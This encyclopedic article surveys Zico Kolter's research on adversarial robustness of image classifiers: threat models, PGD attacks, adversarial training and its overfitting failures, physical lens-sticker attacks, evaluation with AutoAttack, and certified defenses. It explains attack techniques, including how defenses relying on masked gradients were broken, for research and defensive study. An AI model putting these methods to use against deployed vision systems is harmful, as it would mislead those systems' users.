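# Zico Kolter's research on the adversarial robustness of deep networks

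## Adversarial examples and threat models

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition and chatbots, mostly lack it. Researchers demonstrated the weakness in deep image classifiers in 2013, and afterward new attacks often defeated new defenses within months.

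J. Zico Kolter is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and heads its Machine Learning Department. According to the university's *Zico Kolter* page, he also advises Gray Swan, an AI security startup. His research on robustness began around 2017 with image classifiers. Since 2023 it has also covered language models and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the models' safeguards. He did most of this research with students and colleagues, and Eric Wong, his doctoral student until 2020, co-authored much of the early work.

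### The basic definitions

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. In their 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter showed a photograph of a pig that a classifier labeled correctly with 91% confidence. After they added a faint pattern to the photograph, the classifier labeled it an airliner with 99% confidence.

A threat model states what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. In most work on images, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An attack usually succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, but a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "airliner".

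An input's perturbation set contains every altered version of it that the threat model allows. This set is usually a norm ball, which contains every image within a distance epsilon (ε) of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common distance, no pixel may change by more than ε on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

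Robust error is the share of test inputs for which some allowed alteration makes the model wrong, and robust accuracy is one minus that. Leaving the input unchanged is always allowed, so robust error is never lower than ordinary test error.

Training a robust model then becomes a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

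Here *h* is the model, θ is its weights, *S* is a set of inputs *x* with correct labels *y*, and the loss ℓ grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximization looks for the alteration δ, among the allowed alterations Δ, that raises the loss most on one input. The outer minimization chooses weights that keep the average of those worst losses low. The order matters because the attacker moves second and can fit the alteration to the weights the defender has chosen.

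### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows where the trouble comes from. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class according to whether the total, the score, is above or below zero. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the score and may move every pixel by at most ε. The best plan is to lower each pixel that has a positive weight and raise each pixel that has a negative one, always by the full ε. The score then falls by

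$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_n|)=\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

Images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so there are 784 weights, one per pixel. If each weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the attacker can shift the score by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784 without changing any pixel by more than 0.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by about 0.028. The attacker's advantage comes from choosing each pixel's change to move the score in the same direction, and it grows with the number of pixels.

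In this linear case the inner maximization needs no search, since the formula gives the worst alteration directly. Deep networks have no such formula.

### The 2018 tutorial

Kolter and MIT professor Aleksander Mądry taught adversarial robustness together at NeurIPS 2018, a major machine learning conference. According to their slides, Kolter covered adversarial examples, verification and training robust models, and Mądry covered robustness beyond security. In the chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* of their written notes, they organize the field by three ways of handling the inner maximization: searching for a bad alteration, computing the worst one exactly, or bounding how bad it could be.

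The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original image or a random point near it and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each one. It steps in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the perturbation set if the step has left it, and repeats. For an ℓ∞ ball, moving back means clipping each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. In the notes, 20 steps of size 0.01 with ε at 0.1 raised the test error of an ordinary MNIST network from about 1% to 71%.

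Any search of this kind yields only a lower bound on the worst loss, because a better attack may exist. The bound can be far below the true value. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) attacked an ordinary MNIST classifier in two ways at the same ε of 0.1. A single large gradient step produced 50% error, and PGD produced 82%. The one-step attack alone would have understated the robust error by at least 31 percentage points.

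Combinatorial solvers, such as integer programming, find the exact worst case by working through the possible on-off patterns of a network's units. They take so much computation that they only work on small networks. Training with them would require solving one such problem for every example on every pass through the data, which the tutorial describes as impractical. The remaining approach, relaxation, replaces the hard problem with an easier one whose worst case is at least as bad, which gives an upper bound on the loss. If even this bound leaves the label unchanged, the network is proven robust on that example.

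Mądry and Kolter's slides give safety and alignment, as well as security, as reasons to care about adversarial robustness, because people need to understand how learned models fail. The abstract for NeurIPS's *Adversarial Robustness* session adds a link to generalization, meaning how well a model does on data it has not seen. Mądry developed that link in his part of the session. He showed that robust training can need far more data, presenting a theorem about an artificial dataset where one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with the dimension. Robust training can also reduce ordinary accuracy. However, the gradients of robust models looked more meaningful to people, tracing the pictured object where a standard model's gradients looked like noise.

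The tutorial left open which alterations should be allowed. One slide lists norm balls, rotations and a few other options, and describes the choice as "an important question (that we put aside)".

### The objection to norm balls

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sharply criticized the usual answer to that question. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable and could not find a convincing one. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate odd cropping. A spammer writes the whole message from scratch, so there is no original image to stay close to. The literature often uses the example of a stop sign with a subtle pattern on it, but an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss the sign can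 knock it over instead.

They also found that the norm ball poorly approximates human perception. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model misclassifies one. Many defenses make this attack easier because they raise test error on unaltered images.

Gilmer and colleagues backed this up with a small experiment on the best MNIST defense of the time, a network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, the digit stayed readable but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model.

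Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, partly disagreed. He thought that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models, and that small-norm errors rate highly on all three criteria. He also defended the small-norm problem as useful basic research.

The objection undermines claims that a model is safe more than claims that it is vulnerable. An attacker who can edit an image file freely can make any change inside a small norm ball, so a model that fails inside the ball also fails against that attacker. But the attacker can also make changes outside the ball, where a model that is robust inside it may still fail.

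Wong and Kolter acknowledged in the conclusion of their 2018 paper that norm-bounded examples are "by no means the only set of possible attacks" and pointed to printed glasses that fool face recognition and simple rotations that fool image classifiers. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, another participant objected that real attacks may not satisfy the assumptions behind a proof. Kolter agreed that his guarantees held only under a specific threat model, but suggested that a system can still do well when the assumptions are not quite right. His group was already trying other perturbation sets.

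### Moving pixels instead of changing them

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, limited how far brightness may travel across the image. Think of the image as a heap of sand, scaled so that the total is one, with each pixel holding its share. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the lowest cost of reshaping one heap into the other:

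$$d_W(x,x')=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,C_{ij},\qquad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=x'_j$$

Π*ij* is the mass moved from pixel *i* to pixel *j*, and *Cij* is set to the distance between the two pixels. A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel.

PGD is hard to run on such a set because getting back into a Wasserstein ball requires solving an optimization problem whose size grows with the square of the number of pixels. For an ℓ∞ ball, clipping is enough. Wong and colleagues solved an approximate version of the problem with a variant of the Sinkhorn iteration, a fast method of repeated rescaling, and let mass move only within a 5×5-pixel window.

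On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, their attack at radius 0.1 cut a standard network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Training on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 76%. That figure is best read as an upper bound, because *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the approximate method stops well short of the edge of the allowed set, making the attack substantially weaker than it could be. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) fixes flaws in the definition of the threat model so that it covers all images of a given size.

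Shifting a whole image by one pixel produces a Wasserstein distance of 1, ignoring border effects. That is ten times the radius of the main CIFAR-10 result, so the result does not cover this example, which Gilmer and colleagues had used. The certificates of the time, which prove that no allowed change alters a prediction, also did not work for Wasserstein distance. Most of them track a lowest and highest value for each pixel, and even a small Wasserstein radius lets any single pixel reach its minimum or maximum value.

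### A sticker on the lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) placed a transparent sticker printed with a few small dots on the camera lens, whereas earlier physical attacks had mostly altered the object in view. The dots are out of focus, so they appear as faint blurs that a viewer would probably take for dust. The same sticker has to work on every image the camera takes, from any angle and distance.

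An office printer cannot produce every blur an attacker might want, so Li and colleagues measured the blurs it could produce before optimizing a pattern. They printed single dots, photographed a scene with and without each one, and fitted a mathematical model of the blur to the pairs of photographs. Those measurements fixed the dots' size and opacity, so the researchers searched only over each dot's position and ten printable colors.

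Li and colleagues then filmed real objects through stickers with six dots and ran a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on five videos of 1,000 frames each. On average, it gave the attacker's chosen label in about 52% of frames and the correct one in 27%. It labeled a keyboard as a computer mouse in 548 of 1,000 frames. They give no counts for the same objects filmed without a sticker, so it is uncertain how much the stickers reduced accuracy. But random blur would be very unlikely to produce the chosen label half the time, because the classifier has a thousand possible labels.

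The attack requires access to the camera and full knowledge of the network. Li and colleagues tested a single classifier and offered no defense. Other researchers adopted the idea of attacking the optical path. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) lists a later attack that puts a colored film between the lens and the object.

### Perturbation sets learned from data

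Fitting a model of the blur to photographs was already a way of learning a perturbation set from examples. At the National Academies workshop, Kolter suggested going further by using generative models, networks that produce realistic data, to describe what can happen to an image in the physical world. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) did this for changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as different lighting.

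Their method needs pairs of images, an original and a changed version of it. From these pairs they train a generator *g* that takes an image *x* and a short list of numbers *z*, and returns a changed image. The perturbation set is everything the generator can produce while *z* stays small:

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The norm ball still applies, but to the generator's latent input instead of the pixels, so PGD and the other standard tools work unchanged. Wong and Kolter also proved that if the type of generator they used, a conditional variational autoencoder, is trained well enough, the resulting set contains close matches to the real perturbed images.

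For lighting, they used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and trained models to label the material of each part of a scene. Under the worst lighting in the largest learned set, a model trained directly on the varied photographs reached 27.1% accuracy, while one trained against the learned set reached 35.4%. Under the ordinary lighting changes in the test data, the model trained directly on the photographs did better, with 45.2% accuracy compared with 41.7%.

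Both worst-case figures come from attacks inside the learned set, which the better model had trained on. It is unknown how either model would perform under a kind of lighting missing from the photographs. The method also requires someone to collect the pairs, which is feasible for lighting and weather but much harder for an attack nobody has thought of yet.

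## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked versions of its inputs, which are generated anew as training proceeds. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 with a one-step attack. The version that lasted came from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which used the stronger PGD attack instead.

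In each round of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the training program takes a batch of images and runs PGD on each one from a random starting point, with seven steps of 2/255 and ε at 8/255. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their correct labels. It discards the altered images after the update because the new weights are vulnerable to different alterations.

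A result called Danskin's theorem explains why this should work. The gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs:

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big)$$

Here δ* is the worst allowed alteration. If PGD finds it, an ordinary weight update on the altered image is also the right update for the min-max problem. The theorem does not strictly apply, since PGD only approximates the worst case and these networks are not smooth everywhere, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse alterations.

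The drawback is the extra computation. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is about as much work as an ordinary weight update. With seven steps plus the update itself, each round of training takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by 20-step PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images. Network size also mattered, as some small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

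### Training with a single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), Goodfellow's one-step attack, moves every pixel by the full ε. Researchers had largely dismissed it for training because the resulting networks failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work by starting the step from a random point in the perturbation set. They also made the step slightly longer than ε, at 10/255, and clipped the result. With this method, a pass through the data takes about as much computation as two passes of ordinary training.

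They added two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. One is a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises and then falls during training, and the other is lower-precision arithmetic. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in 6 minutes. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, they reached 43% at 2/255 in 12 hours. "Free" adversarial training, an earlier shortcut that updates the image and the weights from the same backward pass, had taken 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and 50 hours on ImageNet.

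Most of the CIFAR-10 speedup came from the DAWNBench techniques and a smaller network, rather than from the one-step attack. Mądry's original code took about 80 hours on Wong and colleagues' hardware. With these changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes, and switching to the one-step attack made training almost three times faster again. With longer training, PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

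Wong and colleagues checked the robustness of small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which does not depend on any attack. They did this because FGSM is a weak attack, and networks trained with it might only look robust. At ε = 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of test images for the network trained with FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues started the step from the original image instead of a random point, the network scored 85.2% on unaltered images and 0.00% against PGD. A step of 16/255 from a random start had the same effect. In this failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting, the network keeps resisting the one-step attack but loses its resistance to PGD within a couple of passes through the data.

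They attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the attacks. A full step from the original image changes almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network is not trained on changes in between and can become robust only at those extreme values. In support of this, PGD attacks on a collapsed network tended to find smaller pixel changes than attacks on a healthy network, where most pixels were pushed close to the limit. A safeguard that takes little compute is to run five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each pass and stop training when accuracy suddenly drops. With this safeguard, the two runs that had failed ended with 38.9% and 40.4% robust accuracy.

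Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, although about 70% of the robustness disappeared. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back.

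Pan's fix resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. No run with the fix collapsed, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without it did. However, the fix depends on a one-step method designed to keep the averaged weights robust, and it does not work with plain FGSM training.

### Overfitting late in training

Full PGD training overfits slowly. In ordinary training, people usually train for as long as they can because test error tends to keep falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust test error throughout. It fell to 43.2% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the schedule first cut the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as robust error on the training images kept falling.

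Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The worst cases were on ImageNet, where continuing to train a publicly released model raised its robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%. In robust overfitting, the gap between training and test performance widens, whereas catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on the training images as well.

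Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training. But that figure came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point and tested with the same architecture and attack, had a robust error of 42.3%.

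The test set is supposed to stand in for unseen data, so using it to choose when to stop training is a form of cheating. Rice and colleagues instead held out 1,000 training images and used those to decide. With a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test set.

They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, masking patches of each image and blending pairs of images. None beat early stopping on its own. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labeled gave a clear improvement, reducing robust error to 40.2%. Wider networks were more robust but still overfit, and the paper does not settle what causes robust overfitting.

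### Several norms at once

A network that resists one kind of change may still be vulnerable to another. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03, and it kept 50.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy fell to 15.6% when the attacker could also choose ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 or ℓ1 changes of up to 12. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels.

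The obvious solution is to run a separate PGD attack for each norm. Training on the most damaging of the three results gave 34.9% accuracy against all the attacks together, and training on all three gave 40.6%. Maini and colleagues instead combined the norms inside a single attack, which they called multi steepest descent:

$$\delta_p=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p}\;\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta_p),y\big)$$

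At each step, the attack computes the best move *v* under each norm *p*, and the projection *P* brings the result back into that norm's ball. The attack then starts the next step from whichever of the three candidates raises the loss most. A network trained this way reached 47.0% accuracy against all the attacks together and 81.1% on unaltered images. Against ℓ∞ attacks alone it reached 48.0%, only 2.7 points below the network trained solely against those attacks.

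This answers only part of Gilmer and colleagues' objection. The attacker has more options, but the perturbation set is still made of norm balls.

### What a failed attack proves

A stronger attack can lower any of these accuracies, because one attack's failure doesn't prove that others would fail. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Each restart repeats the search from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does.

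The search can fail even when a network is not robust. In Pan's collapsing network, robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86%, but ten-step PGD broke the network. This is gradient masking, in which alterations that fool the network still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. Maini and colleagues found it on MNIST, where networks trained with the simpler combinations of norms withstood gradient-based attacks but failed against gradient-free ones.

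Many published defenses turned out to depend on this effect. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially, within the threat models that the defenders had chosen.

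Some of these defenses first cleaned up the image with an operation that had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the operation as normal but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which was accurate enough to guide the attack. Where a defense altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Mądry's adversarial training, one of the two defenses that did not rely on masked gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

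Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing because it is flawed rather than because the network is robust. It is suspicious if an attack works better with one step than with many, or if an attacker who cannot see the network does better than one who can. An attack with no limit on its changes can replace the image entirely, so it is broken if it doesn't always succeed.

Defenders responded by testing against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense, but these tests were also inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which came with adaptive tests. They reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Their attacks were simpler than the defenders' own, and much of the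 work went into finding a loss that gradient steps could raise. A common mistake among defenders was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard test still helps, because it sets a minimum that every defense has to meet. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced such a test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks that need no tuning, including versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and an attack that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if none of the four makes the network misclassify it. The variety of attacks matters. For one defense, switching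 one of the PGD attacks to aim at specific wrong labels cut the measured accuracy from 62.0% to 56.3%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defenses with AutoAttack. It restricts entries that use randomness or an internal optimization loop, since these often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each model. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, as of April 2026:

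| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Wong and colleagues | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks differ in size, so the table does not isolate the effect of each training method. Pan's one-step method has since reached 50.45% under AutoAttack.

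Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues introduced the leading model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Its training method derives directly from Mądry's, with ten PGD steps per batch and the TRADES loss. The main change is scale. The model trained on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

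A different model would rank first if AutoAttack were the only test. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operation that is added after training and removes small variations in a network's internal features. Adding it to Bartoldson's network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. But when attackers adapted the gradient calculation to the new operation, accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's.

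Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. The robust models were on average 12 points less accurate than that classifier, and about 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture. Bartoldson's model is 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier. Results are still worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading model on RobustBench gets 75.2% of unaltered images right and 42.7% under attack.

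Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that more scale will close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a trend that levels off near 90% robust accuracy. They estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

In a small study, people classified only about 90% of these images correctly. They misread some of the same images that fooled the best model, because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fit. At 8/255, the perturbation set therefore contains some images that a good classifier should label differently from the originals, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target.

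## Certified defenses

AutoAttack and similar tests can show only that particular attacks failed. A certificate proves that no alteration in the perturbation set changes the model's prediction for one given input, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. An input without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof method may be too weak to show it.

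Certificates can also help detect adversarial examples after deployment, when the correct label is unknown. Wong and Kolter pointed out in 2018 that if the prediction on an image is certified, the image cannot be an adversarial example made by altering a correctly classified image within ε. Flagging every uncertified image therefore catches all such examples, along with some harmless images.

### A convex bound on the outputs

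Wong and Kolter's method applies to networks built from linear layers and ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the image varies within the perturbation set, the network's class scores form a set of reachable outputs. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that set, the network is robust on the image. But the set has a complicated, non-convex shape, and checking it exactly requires combinatorial solvers, which work only on small networks.

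Wong and Kolter enclose the reachable set in a larger convex set that is easier to check. Suppose a ReLU unit's input *ẑ* always lies between ℓ and *u*. If both bounds are positive, the output equals the input, and if both are negative, the output is zero. If the range includes zero, they replace the bent line of the ReLU with a triangle around it, which allows any output *z* that satisfies

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge \hat z,\qquad z\le \frac{u\,(\hat z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

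With bounds of −1 and 1, the upper limit is (*ẑ* + 1)/2. At input 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.5. This slack builds up over layers. If the next layer adds 100 such units with weights of 0.1, the relaxed total can be 5 higher than the true one. The next ReLU unit then has a wider range of possible inputs, which makes its triangle larger.

All the constraints are now linear. To check whether an attacker could make the network read a handwritten 3 as an 8, one minimizes the score for 3 minus the score for 8 over the convex set. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. If the minimum is positive for each of the nine wrong digits, the image has a certificate.

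Solving nine such programs for every image would still be far too slow for training. Wong and Kolter avoid this through duality. Each linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any permitted solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum, so a reasonable guess is enough for a valid proof.

They showed that one backward pass through the network, much like the pass that computes gradients, produces a permitted solution. The pass applies each layer's weights in reverse order. At each ReLU unit it multiplies by 1 if the unit is always on, by 0 if it is always off, and by *u*/(*u* − ℓ) if it could be either, which is 1/2 in the example above. The resulting lower bound on the score difference has three parts:

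$$J = m-\varepsilon\,\lVert v\rVert_1+\sum_{j}\ell_j\,[\nu_j]_+$$

Here *m* is the score difference on the unaltered image, calculated with those multipliers, and *v* is the result of the backward pass at the pixels. The middle term is the same amount by which an attacker can lower a linear classifier's score difference. The sum over the uncertain units accounts for their slack. Each νj measures how strongly unit *j* can lower the score difference, the brackets keep only positive values, and ℓj is negative, so every term in the sum lowers the bound.

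The bounds ℓ and *u* come from the same calculation, applied one layer at a time. This step takes the most computation because it passes a separate vector through the network for every pixel and every uncertain unit.

Training then minimizes the loss computed from this bound, whereas adversarial training minimizes the loss on attacked images. This favors weights for which the bound is tight. Without this training, the method can be useless. On an ordinary MNIST network at ε = 0.1, it certified no images, even though PGD failed to fool the network on 18% of them.

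After training on the bound, the MNIST network had 1.80% error on unaltered images and 4.11% under PGD, with a certified upper bound of 5.82%. The true robust error therefore lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. For 171 of the 10,000 test images, PGD found no alteration that caused an error, but the method could not prove that none existed. The only other guarantee on MNIST at the time was an upper bound of 35% error, from a method that another group developed concurrently for two-layer networks.

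Training took about 5 hours on one GPU and used between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter called the calculation "completely infeasible" for inputs the size of an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 input values, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

### Splitting the uncertain units

Later verifiers remove much of the slack by picking an uncertain ReLU unit and splitting the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The unit is linear in each case, so its triangle is no longer needed. If the lower bound is positive in both cases, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits another unit. This procedure, called branch and bound, eventually gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with every split.

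Fast methods for computing bounds could not make full use of the splits. Suppose two quantities *a* and *b* each lie between −1 and 1, and a split adds the constraint that *a* − *b* is at least zero. When a fast method bounded another unit that depended on *a* and *b*, it did not use this constraint. Linear programming solvers could include it, but they were slow and hard to run on GPUs.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021), which Kolter co-authored with Wang, Zhang and others, solved this problem by attaching an adjustable number β to each split. Any β of zero or more gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the bound with a few gradient steps and stop at any time. With the best settings, the bound is as tight as the linear program's. The verifier can also tighten the bounds on the intermediate layers, which sometimes makes it more accurate than a linear program that keeps those bounds fixed.

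Beta-CROWN's improvement was large on networks that were adversarially trained but not trained for certification. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, CROWN, a fast method that does not use splitting, certified 1.0% of 200 test images. Beta-CROWN certified 70.5%, taking an average of 21 seconds per image, and PGD attacks showed that no method could certify more than 76.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, Beta-CROWN certified 46.5% against an upper bound of 65.0%, a wider gap than on the MNIST network.

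A verifier built on this method, α,β-CROWN, won the annual competition for such tools in 2021 and again in 2026. In 2026, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or finding a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The problems also covered areas outside image recognition, such as aircraft collision avoidance. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

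The winner also proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet network with 138 million weights. Some of these allowed changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel, but the benchmark's description does not give the size of the changes.

Certifying accurate networks against larger changes is still difficult. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with a recent certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best network had 66.0% certified accuracy and 83.5% accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, the figures were 35.5% and 57.2%. The leading network on RobustBench has 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, but a better attack could lower that number.

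Slow verification can also make it unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, a wider version of the network had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but the verifier timed out on 14.3% of images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. The wider network's true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the narrower one's from 66.0% to 72.6%.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer, without analyzing the network's internals. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee for this approach in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy limits how much any one record in a database can affect a randomized output, and they applied the same mathematics to the pixels of an image. They also trained the first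 certifiably robust ImageNet classifier, but their guarantee understated how robust it was.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise. Let *f* be any classifier, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

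$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If the top class has probability *pA* and the runner-up has probability *pB*, no alteration with an ℓ2 size below *R* can change the answer of *g*, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

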